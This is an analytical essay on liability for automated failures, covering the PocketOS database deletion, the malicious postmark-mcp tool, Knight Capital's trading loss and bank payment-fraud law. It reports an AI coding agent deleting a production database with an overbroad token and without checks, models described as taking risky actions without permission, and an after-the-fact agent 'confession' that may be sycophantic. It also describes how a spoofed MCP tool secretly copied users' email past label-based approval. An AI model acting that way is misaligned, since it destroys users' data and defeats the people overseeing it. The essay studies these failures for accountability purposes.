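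**Anthropic** controlled how the model was trained, and it had published a warning about this kind of behaviour. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, describes the model as "at times overly agentic", taking risky actions without asking the user's permission. Anthropic judged that none of the issues it found reached a concerning level. Earlier in April, The American Bazaar had reported on tests in which the model found and used other users' authentication tokens, which is very close to what happened at PocketOS. The warning puts some responsibility on Cursor, which chose to offer the model and could build checks around it, but it would be unreasonable to expect every small customer to read a document of more than 200 pages.

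Better training could have made the deletion less likely. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of later Anthropic tests, reports a destructive rate of 40–48% for Opus 4.6 in one set of Claude Code scenarios, compared with 18–25% for a newer model, Mythos Preview. The testers had supplied the beginning of the model's output, so these figures do not show how often such actions happen in ordinary use. Newer models have not ended the problem. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

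**Railway** decided which token scopes to offer, what a deletion did and how backups were stored, so it had the most ways to prevent the loss. It also knew that agents were using its platform. Abdelwahab acknowledges that they had done so for some time, and differently from people. Crane says that Railway promoted its hosted connection for agents the day before the incident, and that customers had been asking for scoped tokens for years.

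Within days, Railway began delaying deletions made through the API by 48 hours, during which customers can undo them, and it delayed the deletion of backups as well. It also promised to make each token's scope clearer. In September, Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced terminal commands that restore a database to an earlier moment as a separate copy, leaving the original in place.

Abdelwahab also recommends the hosted connection, which offers agents a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because any agent with a terminal and a stored token could bypass the connection, as PocketOS's agent did. The delay is better protection because it also covers the API.

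The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* names Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers and PocketOS and Crane as the deployers. It lists Railway's API as an implicated system but does not include Railway among the responsible parties, so a reader who relied on it would overlook the company best placed to make the deletion reversible.

All four companies contributed to the loss. Formal measures of causation might rank them by how much each contributed, but could not show which of them had a duty to act.

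### The 48-hour delay and reasonable care

Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API took effect immediately and could not be undone. This difference is strong evidence against Railway because it suggests that the company had foreseen accidental deletions and had a precaution that worked and was practical to use.

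Other providers offered similar protection. Commenters on Hacker News pointed to a setting on some Amazon services that blocks deletion until a separate request turns it off. They also said that Google's database service can keep backups for several days after a customer deletes the database.

In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. Railway's change to the API would probably fall under that rule, but the delay in the dashboard would not, because it existed before the accident.

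Railway could reply that the two routes had different users. People clicking through a dashboard make slips, whereas API commands usually came from scripts written in advance, which relied on each command running immediately. That distinction was reasonable until agents began to use the API. An agent may write a new command for each task, and often nobody reviews it before it runs.

The danger was also public knowledge by then. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a series of outages at Amazon. Internal documents had originally cited AI-assisted changes as a factor. Amazon said only one incident involved AI and that the cause was its own systems, which had let a user's error have a "broader impact than it should have". Under either explanation, a cloud provider had good reason to limit the damage a single mistaken command could do.

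It is less clear that a confirmation step would have helped. Several commenters argued that the agent would have answered yes, although another pointed out that nobody knows how it would have responded to a warning. Crane asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. That would be safer, but it would break scripts that routinely delete temporary resources. A delay lets those scripts run and gives the owner time to notice a mistake. Crane noticed this one within ten minutes, so with a delay he could have reversed it that afternoon.

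A court could reasonably find that Railway had taken too little care and still reduce any award because PocketOS had no recent independent backup.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this reply as the agent's written, on-the-record admission.

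The agent's confession carries less weight than a person's would, because the agent does not remember what it did and has nothing to lose by admitting it. A language model produces a reply by continuing the text it has been given, which would normally include its instructions, the earlier commands and the user's question. Commenters on Hacker News explained that the model no longer had access to the internal computations that produced the deletion request. Another model given the same transcript might have written much the same confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that AI agents can be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear.

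One commenter objected that people invent reasons for their actions too, and cited patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Those patients are a special case, and most people have at least some insight into their own reasons. A better defence of the confession is that a model may point out something in the transcript that a human reader missed, so an investigator could use the confession as a source of leads to check.

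Much of the agent's account can be checked. The configuration files would show whether the rules were as quoted, and the session log would show whether anyone had requested a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The claim that it guessed the deletion would stay within staging is much harder to confirm. If true, it would suggest that the agent misunderstood how Railway's volumes work across environments, but it is also the most natural explanation to write afterwards. Text the model produced before sending the request would be better evidence, though it might not reflect the real cause either.

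Gizmodo noticed odd punctuation and spacing in the published confession, which is another reason to obtain the original session file. The confession describes the agent's supposed failings at length but never mentions the token, so it doesn't explain why Railway accepted the request.

### What the published records leave open

| Question | What is established | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | Routine work in staging, according to Crane | The exact request and the steps that followed |
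| What ran? | A deletion request that both companies reproduce | Whether staging shared the volume or the agent picked the wrong one |
| What did the token allow? | Access to the whole account | What Railway's screen displayed when Crane created it |
| What did the instructions forbid? | Guessing and destructive git commands, as quoted | The full rules and their versions |
| Did Cursor check the command? | The command ran, and Crane saw no confirmation step | The approval settings and any allow rules |
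| Were there backups? | Railway recovered the data | Which copy it used, and why this took until Sunday |

Cursor's approval settings are the most important missing information, because they would help divide responsibility between Cursor and PocketOS. Railway's records probably don't show them. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the request like one from a person's command line or an automated script, so a log of the token alone would identify the account but not who or what had used it.

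### Claims and public statements

Crane wrote on 25 April that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel, but no lawsuit appears to have followed. Recovering the data removed much of the loss PocketOS could have claimed. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Crane thanking God for the recovery and proposing to work with Railway on its tools. The rental firms had still lost time and possibly business. Their most obvious claim would be against PocketOS, which could then try to recover the cost from its suppliers.

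ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report includes no reply from either company. Tom's Hardware had not seen a statement from them, so Railway was the only one of the three vendors to explain its part publicly.

American regulators may take an interest in such cases. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, objected in September to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. PocketOS differs somewhat, because its agent apparently went against its instructions, though it used access that people had left available to it. Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court decision yet supports Ferguson's remarks.

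## Postmark-mcp: tools that do not do what they declare

PocketOS's agent wrote its own request to its cloud provider. Many agents instead use tools that others published, and an approval policy may rely on what the publisher declares about each tool. In September 2025, the publisher of an email tool called postmark-mcp released a version that secretly copied users' messages to an outsider.

### How a tool describes itself

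The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building with it.

Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools to agents. The server may run on the user's computer or on the publisher's machines. The agent's software, called the client, requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, description and required inputs. When the AI model chooses a tool, the client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

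An entry can also carry labels, which MCP calls annotations. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) describe four that matter for safety: whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive or only add something, whether a call is safe to repeat, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. Labels are optional, and a tool without any counts as potentially destructive by default. If the letting company's tool used MCP and its client followed that default, somebody at the software firm must have set the "non-destructive" label. But the maintainers admit that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

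The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. But each client decides which servers to trust, and according to the maintainers, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. A user who installs a tool to try it out may therefore have unknowingly vouched for its labels.

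### The email tool that changed

The real Postmark delivers email for other businesses' software. It said in a public statement that it had nothing to do with postmark-mcp and had never published an MCP server on npm, the public library of JavaScript code where the package appeared. An impostor had used its name, "built trust over 15 versions" and added the secret copying in version 1.0.16.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national computer security team, dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the impostor spent about two days building trust, and the high version number made the tool look more established than it was.

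According to The Stack, a technology news site, the tool worked as intended apart from the copying, so users had no malfunction to notice. The security company Koi discovered the change. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025), a security database entry of 26 September, rates it critical and credits Koi's Idan Dardikman with the finding. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public vulnerability database entry, confirms that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16.

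The package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted its developer, but installed copies stayed on people's machines. Paubox, another email company, puts the total at 1,643 downloads. That figure does not show how many people had email stolen, since some downloads may have been harmless versions and one person can download a package many times.

None of the four MCP labels would have revealed the change. An email tool is correctly labeled as not read-only and as reaching outside systems, and both labels were still correct for version 1.0.16. A policy that checked only labels would have treated the harmless and malicious versions alike.

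The agent's log would not have helped much either. It would show a call to email a particular customer and a reply that the tool had sent the message, both accurate. Postmark advised users to check their email logs, which were a better source because the delivery service could record a recipient the agent had never named. Those logs are the kind of independent second record that Zhao's proof requires.

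### What an allow rule hands to the registrant

According to the review criteria for Anthropic's directory of Claude tools, a tool's labels determine its automatic permissions in Claude. Tools labeled read-only can run without the user confirming each call, while tools labeled destructive always prompt the user. Approval therefore depends on how the registrant labels the tool.

The letting company's rule likewise left registrants to decide which tools counted as non-destructive, including tools they published after the manager approved the rule. The registrant was in effect a second author of the policy, and it deserves much of the blame if its label was false.

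The engineer is also to blame. The maintainers warn that "an untrusted server can lie" and advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment. An engineer who approves calls because of an untrusted server's label has ignored that advice, and so has an agent developer who builds a client to do it. The company could instead rely on its own evidence by writing an allow rule for one named tool, in a version it has tested.

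If a false label leads the client to skip its own confirmation prompt, usually nothing else stops the call, because few destructive tools have a confirmation step on the server. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of tools in 1,000 public code repositories, estimates that about 90% of destructive tools lack one, much like Railway's interface in the PocketOS case. The estimate relies on a hand check of 40 repositories, but it stays between 87% and 91% if any single one is left out.

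### Mistake, carelessness, change and deceit

Some wrong labels are honest mistakes, because people disagree about what "destructive" means. MCP contrasts destructive changes with ones that only add something, so a registrant could reasonably label an email tool non-destructive. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the rules for its tool directory, sending a message that can't be unsent is destructive. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, human reviewers disputed the classification of 5 of 60 tools, all of which performed actions the reviewers considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

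*Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a submission that OpenAI rejected because its labels didn't appear to match what its tools did. The developer believed the cause was a tool labelled read-only that created a temporary session on the developer's server. The label was wrong but would probably have harmed nobody.

A registrant is careless if a simple test would have exposed the error. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers maintain descriptions together with the code and claim only functions they have built. Suppose the letting company's supplier had planned an archive, never finished it and published the description anyway. The supplier would have little excuse, even if it meant no harm. Such errors seem common, since OpenAI lists incorrect or missing labels among the usual reasons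 for rejecting a tool.

A label can also become false after someone has approved the tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of the quality of tool descriptions, notes that an accurate description can become outdated when the code changes. The registrant has the first duty because it knows what it changed. An approver who tested the original version carefully has done nothing wrong, but a deployer that installs every update without review relies on the registrant's care each time.

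If the tool runs on the deployer's own computers, the deployer can keep it at one version and test updates before installing them. The deployer can't do this if the tool runs on the publisher's machines. The MCP specification recommends that servers notify clients when their list of tools changes, but a publisher can change a tool's code without changing its entry in the list, and this need not trigger a notice. An investigator therefore needs the tool's version from the provenance record, or at least the time of the call, to match the call to the publisher's release history. A log that recorded only the tool's name would look the same before and after the change to postmark-mcp.

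Most of the blame for postmark-mcp belongs to the registrant, who deliberately deceived users by borrowing Postmark's name and secretly copying their email. Users could have discovered the first deception by looking for the tool on Postmark's website. A company that sent confidential email through the tool without checking was careless, but that is minor compared with the registrant's theft.

To tell whether a registrant lied about a tool or labeled it carelessly, an investigator would need evidence of what the registrant knew, such as earlier bug reports, messages between developers or the history of the code. In the postmark-mcp case, the impersonation makes an innocent explanation hard to believe.

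### What registries check and disclaim

The Model Context Protocol project (2025) launched its official registry as a preview on 8 September, a week before the date ThaiCERT gives for the postmark-mcp upload. The registry's entries point to packages on services such as npm or to servers on the internet, and it doesn't store the tools itself. According to the project's documentation, *The MCP Registry*, the registry verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. It leaves security scanning to the services that host the packages and to the marketplaces that reuse its data.

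*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry removes malware when it can, but keeps servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. Under the Model Context Protocol's terms of service (2025), publishers agree not to submit malware or falsely imply that another company is behind a server. The operators provide the registry "as is", disclaim responsibility for every server in it and recommend that users evaluate each one before using it.

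These warnings are in tension with the *Registry Charter*'s goal, set for the Model Context Protocol's registry, of letting people install servers "with confidence", but they are clear enough that an engineer could not reasonably treat a listing as proof of testing. The registry was still in preview on 12 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI's *The MCP Registry Is the New App Store for Legal AI*. An operator that checks so little has a correspondingly limited duty, at least until someone reports a malicious tool. If the operator then left the tool in place, the disclaimer would be a poor moral defence and perhaps a poor legal one.

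Anthropic and OpenAI promise more for their own directories:

| Check | Official MCP Registry | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Control of an account or domain | Verified contact details | Verified identity of the person or business |
| Labels | Left to others | Required and expected to match the tool | Required, with a written justification for each |
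| Testing | Left to others | Automatic scan, with hands-on tests for some tools | Automated scans or manual reviews |
| Later changes | Left to others | Ongoing review | Automated checks of changed descriptions and labels |

By default, Anthropic lists a tool as "Community" after an automatic scan. Its reviewers test every function of a tool only if Anthropic selects it for "Verified" status, but Anthropic states that tools run the same way under either status. A tool labeled read-only can therefore run without the user's confirmation even if no one at Anthropic has tried it. Since Anthropic requires the labels and lets them control permissions, it shares responsibility for checking them.

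Under Anthropic's directory terms, however, a publisher that registers a tool guarantees that its information is accurate and agrees to cover claims against Anthropic arising from the tool. Anthropic may test tools but accepts no obligation to monitor them.

OpenAI periodically compares each tool's current description and labels with the published ones and holds back changes until they pass automated checks. But OpenAI keeps only the definition, not the server's code. A publisher can change the code without a new review if the tool still matches its published definition. A tool that secretly made copies would no longer match, but comparing definitions would not detect this.

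### An identified publisher, an anonymous one and one with no money

A valid digital signature on a tool shows that someone holding a particular key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. If the key belongs to a verified account, the signature also identifies that account. Checking a signature could have exposed the false name of postmark-mcp to anyone who compared the publisher with the real company. It would not have exposed the hidden copying, because the developer could have signed version 1.0.16 as validly as the harmless version before it. Someone who stole an honest publisher's key could also produce a valid signature.

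Impostors still rely on users not checking. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (June 2026) describes a package that posed as the official MCP server for the Postgres database and, when installed, sent out information about the user's computer.

ThaiCERT identifies the developer of postmark-mcp only by a username, "phanpak". A victim could ask a court to order npm to disclose the account details, but these may be false or lead to a country where a judgment is hard to enforce. OpenAI's identity check would at least tell the victim whom to sue, but the registrant might be unable to pay. Anthropic's right to compensation from registrants has the same weakness.

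So an allow rule that relies on labels can shift blame to someone who will never pay compensation. The tenants would still turn first to the letting company, which chose the tool and held their documents. EU product liability law can also hold the maker of a defective component liable, but that is little help if nobody can find the maker.

A deployer should therefore consider who would cover the losses if the label were false before it lets a tool run unattended. Hobbyists publish useful software for free, so a deployer need not refuse every tool from a small or anonymous developer. It can run such a tool in a sandbox, on a fixed version, with access only to data whose loss or disclosure would do little harm. An email tool needs more caution because it has to handle the messages it sends, so a company with confidential mail has good reason to insist on a publisher it can identify and sue.

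## Knight Capital: a regulator decides who owns automated controls

A company that lets a tool run because of its publisher's label is letting the publisher decide part of its approval policy. American stockbrokers may not give outsiders that kind of control over the automatic checks on orders they send to an exchange. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted the Market Access Rule. It makes each broker with direct access to an exchange responsible for those checks and requires the broker's chief executive to certify them every year. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, whose trading software failed on 1 August 2012. The software was not AI, but it sent millions of orders that no person had looked at.

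### The server that missed an update

Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the case, traces the failure to Knight's order router, SMARS. The router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues.

In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was filled.

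Seven years later, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a setting on an order that tells the router which code to run. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

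On the eighth server, the flag still started Power Peg. When the programme opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders ran through the old code, and the router kept sending child orders for each one no matter how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

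From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". All were sent before the market opened at 9:30, while there was still time to fix the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts or given anyone the job of reading them, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a failing system. Its technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

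### Which checks the orders passed

The 212 customer orders were valid, so the checks at the start of Knight's system had no reason to stop them. The error arose later, inside the router, where Knight had very little to catch it:

| Check | What it covered | Why it did not stop the trading |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before the router | Errors in incoming orders | The incoming orders were correct |
| Price cap | Prices more than 9.5% beyond the best price in the market | It did not cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, such as these |
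| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Excess or repeated child orders | Knight had no such check |
| $2 million limit on one internal account | Positions held there, including trades that Knight could not match to a customer's order | Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders |
| Limit on the whole firm's exposure | Knight's total risk | Knight had no such limit that could block an order automatically |
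| Position monitor | Trades already made | It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind in heavy trading |

Senior staff saw a large position building up in the internal account when the market opened. But the account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but did not send this information to the router.

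The missing comparison would have needed only simple arithmetic and would have worked whatever caused the fault. AI agents could have similar checks. The letting company's policy checked the clean-up tool's label before the tool ran. If the company's storage host had held back any deletion of more than a few hundred files, the false label would have mattered much less.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

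The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to reject orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

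The controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains that this requirement applies even when a broker gives customers direct access to the market. A customer's software may write the order, but the order must pass the broker's own checks before it reaches the exchange. A broker may assign some legal compliance checks to a customer that is a registered broker and knows the end client better. The assigning broker remains responsible for those checks, and it may not assign the financial checks at all.

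Brokers can use checks built by an outside supplier, but the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) states that they may not rely merely on what the supplier says about those checks, even if the supplier is an exchange. A similar rule for AI agents would have prohibited the letting company's policy.

The SEC found that Knight had been violating the rule since 14 July 2011, the day brokers first had to comply and more than a year before the accident. Knight was therefore breaking the rule even while its router worked normally. In a negligence case, by contrast, a court decides who had a duty to take care only after somebody has suffered harm. The provenance records proposed for AI agents leave out who adopted the policy, but the rule covers this by requiring a broker to keep its policy, its reviews and a certificate signed by a named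 executive.

Knight's certificate shows that a signature can be weak evidence of compliance. In March 2012, its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls complied. Eight senior employees who had signed statements with a similar error also believed the controls complied.

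The reviews behind these signatures were poor. Staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight's written description of its controls left out a trading desk until July 2012. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when the same desk mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

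Certification settles who had a duty to ask about the controls. But a chief executive who relies on eight assurances may know little more about a router than a tired user knows about the command in the latest approval prompt. The *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing as the basis for the certificate, and a signature without those tests adds little protection.

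### Whom the SEC held responsible

The SEC charged only the firm, Knight Capital Americas. It censured Knight, imposed a $12 million penalty and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC called the violation wilful, which in securities law means that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking a rule.

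The order does not name the technician who missed the server. It says that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have prevented the accident. This is fair to the technician, because anyone who installs software by hand will eventually miss a server, and a second person could have caught the mistake in minutes. Other people had left Power Peg on the servers, moved its counter, reused its flag and ignored the emails, so this was also a problem of many hands, spread over nine years. Blaming the technician would have created what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

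The SEC also did not charge the chief executive or the people who reviewed the controls. Thompson would object to holding only the firm responsible. In its order, the SEC described the missing procedures and failed reviews in enough detail for a firm to redesign the jobs involved, but did not say whether any individual reviewer should have known better. FINRA later moved slightly closer to individual responsibility. Its guidance lists a 2016 notice about a rule that requires a firm's staff to register if they design or significantly modify trading algorithms.

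The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. According to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and the firm later combined with Getco, a rival that had helped rescue it. Most of the harm therefore fell on the firm that controlled the software. With AI agents, the harm may fall on outsiders, such as the letting company's tenants, and a deployer that loses little has less reason to be careful.

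Knight's trading also affected outsiders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. As a result, some investors got worse prices and others got better ones. The penalty went to the US Treasury, so the investors who lost money got none of it. The Market Access Rule determines who must maintain the controls, but it doesn't provide compensation when they fail.

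### A customer's agent at a licensed broker

Knight wrote the router, installed the update, chose the checks and employed everyone involved, so the SEC did not have to divide responsibility between companies. Someone investigating an AI agent's action usually would have to.

Retail trading is a good test of whether the rule works for a longer chain. On 27 May 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that Public, Coinbase and SoFi introduced their own agent products between March and June. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell explain in LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) that Robinhood's customers can review each trade beforehand or let the agent trade without asking. The agent can see all of a customer's accounts but can trade only in a separate account that the customer funds.

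In its launch statement, Robinhood (2026) wrote that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents and is not responsible for losses from their decisions. That disclaimer cannot remove a broker's duties under the Market Access Rule. In their answers, SEC staff say the rule covers all orders, including computer-generated ones. The duty falls on whichever broker has direct access to the exchange, and that may be a different firm if the customer's broker passes its orders on. If an agent got stuck in a loop like Knight's router, that broker would be responsible for a missing check, whoever had built the agent.

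The rule would do much less for a customer whose agent misread a news story and put all the money in the account into one company. The order would pass every check because it would be affordable, at the market price and not a duplicate. The checks are meant to protect the broker and the market from runaway orders rather than to protect customers from bad decisions. A LexBlog article predicts that the developer, the platform and the user will dispute responsibility for that kind of harm. It also notes that many fraud and manipulation rules require intent, which is hard to establish if no person chose the trade.

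Deciding who should own the checks is harder outside finance. Only certain firms can send orders directly to an exchange, so every agent's trade has to pass through a regulated company. An agent with a valid token can delete a company's files without going through a regulated intermediary. In the PocketOS case, Railway came closest to the broker's position, because every deletion went through its software. The letting company's storage host was in a similar position, but only the letting company knew which files mattered. A legislature that wanted a Market Access Rule for agents would have to choose between the host and its customer or give each a different duty.

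Under a rule like this one, an executive would certify the checks on an AI agent rather than the agent itself. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes, which might make any certification seem unreasonable. But a spending limit or a cap on deletions works the same way whichever model is behind the request, and staff can test it.

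### Regulators and trading agents in 2026

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) came closest to extending this approach to AI. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) states that an investment firm using a third party's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules. The firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must run its own checks on their orders, and only the firm may change the limits used in those checks.

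ESMA also expects firms to catch loops by comparing the total of all child orders with the parent order, a check that Knight lacked. For AI, ESMA advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

The briefing is not binding, and it discusses AI in trading algorithms generally rather than agents that customers connect to their own accounts. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, a trade press article, calls it the clearest direction from EU regulators so far but doubts that ESMA has fully worked out how to deal with such agents.

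American regulators have mostly offered advice. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the practices that FINRA suggested to brokerage firms on 7 December. They include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access for agents to trading or payment systems. The last practice is hard to reconcile with products designed to let a customer's agent trade, although FINRA may have had firms' internal agents in mind.

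In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the House of Representatives asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations, and what liability the agent's developer bears. They asked for answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published any. No regulator appears to have penalised a broker under a rule of this kind for trades that a customer's AI agent made.

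## Bank payment orders: who pays when a security check passes a fraud

The Market Access Rule compensates nobody when a broker's checks fail, but American law on business payments assigns the loss. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that all fifty states have adopted in nearly identical form, covers payment orders, in which a business instructs its bank to send money. If a thief sends an order in the business's name and the bank's software accepts it, which of them loses the money usually depends on whether the security check was reasonable. Courts have therefore had to examine automated approval policies in some detail.

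### How Article 4A divides the loss

Suppose a thief logs in to a building firm's bank account and orders a $20,000 payment. The bank bears the loss unless it can show that the order binds the firm. Section 202 of the New York Uniform Commercial Code, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), sets the conditions for this.

An order binds the firm if the firm authorised it or the law of agency makes the firm answerable for it. This seldom helps a bank, which receives only an electronic message and can't tell who sent it. Section 202 therefore also lets the bank charge the firm for an order that nobody at the firm authorised, if:

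- the firm and the bank had agreed on a security procedure for verifying orders;
- the procedure was commercially reasonable; and
- the bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith, followed the procedure and obeyed any recorded instruction from the firm restricting which orders it could accept.

A security procedure might use passwords, encryption or a call back to the customer. Since 3 June 2026, the New York Uniform Commercial Code's *Security Procedure* (2025) has specified that requiring orders to come from a known email address, IP address or phone number does not by itself count as a security procedure.

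A judge decides whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The procedure need not be the best available. The law also treats a procedure as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable one and agreed in writing to be bound by any order that passes it.

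Section 203 of the New York Uniform Commercial Code, *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, lets the firm shift the loss back to the bank. The firm must prove that the order was not caused by anyone it had entrusted with payments, or by anyone who got access or security information from a source the firm controlled. Whether the firm was at fault doesn't matter. The firm bears the loss if the thief got the password from the firm's own computer, and the bank bears it if the leak was inside the bank. A bank can also agree in writing to bear more of the loss than the law requires.

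When the bank bears the loss, section 204 requires it to refund the payment with interest. Under the New York Uniform Commercial Code's *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report* (2018), a firm loses the interest but keeps the refund if it carelessly fails to report the fraud within a reasonable time, which is at most 90 days after the bank notifies it of the payment. Banks can't avoid these rules through their standard terms, whereas Anthropic's terms exclude or cap most of its liability.

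### Patco: the software raised the alarm and nobody acted

Patco, a small construction company in Maine, used online banking at Ocean Bank mainly to pay its staff. It made these payments on Fridays from the same office computers, and the largest was $36,634.74. In May 2009, thieves used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to order six payments over about a week, totalling $588,851.26. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, which left Patco $345,444.43 short.

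*Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit's ruling on Patco's appeal, describes how the bank's software scored every order for risk from 0 to 1,000. Patco's usual scores ranged from 10 to 214. The thieves' orders, which came from an unfamiliar computer and sent money to people Patco had never paid, scored between 563 and 790. But nobody at the bank monitored the scores or called Patco. One of Patco's owners learned of the thefts from a letter about transfers that had failed because the account numbers were invalid.

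The software was designed to ask extra security questions when a score exceeded 750. In June 2008, however, the bank had lowered the payment amount that also triggered these questions from $100,000 to $1. Patco's staff had to answer them every time, so a high score no longer triggered anything extra. The change also gave keyloggers, malicious programs that record typing, more chances to capture the answers. The supplier of the scoring system had warned in 2005 against relying on frequent security questions.

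The First Circuit reversed the district court's ruling for the bank and held that the procedure was commercially unreasonable because of the bank's "collective failures taken as a whole". The bank had made fraud easier by changing the threshold, ignored Patco's regular pattern of payments, and failed to act on its own warnings. It knew of at least two earlier frauds in which thieves had used customers' passwords and answers to security questions. Other local banks reviewed suspicious payments by hand or gave customers devices that generated one-time passwords.

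The court left open whether Patco had any responsibilities of its own. Patco's malware scan had deleted a key that investigators needed to find out what the malware might have captured. The judges suggested that the two sides consider settling. People's United, which owned Ocean Bank, later agreed to reimburse $345,000, as Koenig (2012) reported in *After Sanford company's money stolen, court rules banks are responsible if hacked*.

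### Choice Escrow: the customer refused the stricter check

Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, held money for people buying property. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered "dual control", under which one employee enters a payment and a second, with a separate password, approves it. Choice declined and signed a waiver acknowledging the risk. It also declined to set a daily limit on transfers.

In November 2009, Choice forwarded a warning about online fraud to the bank and asked whether it could limit transfers to foreign banks. The bank replied that it could not block only foreign transfers and again recommended dual control. Choice refused again, saying that one employee was often alone in the office. Four months later, a thief used a virus to obtain an employee's password and imitate her computer, then sent $440,000 to Cyprus.

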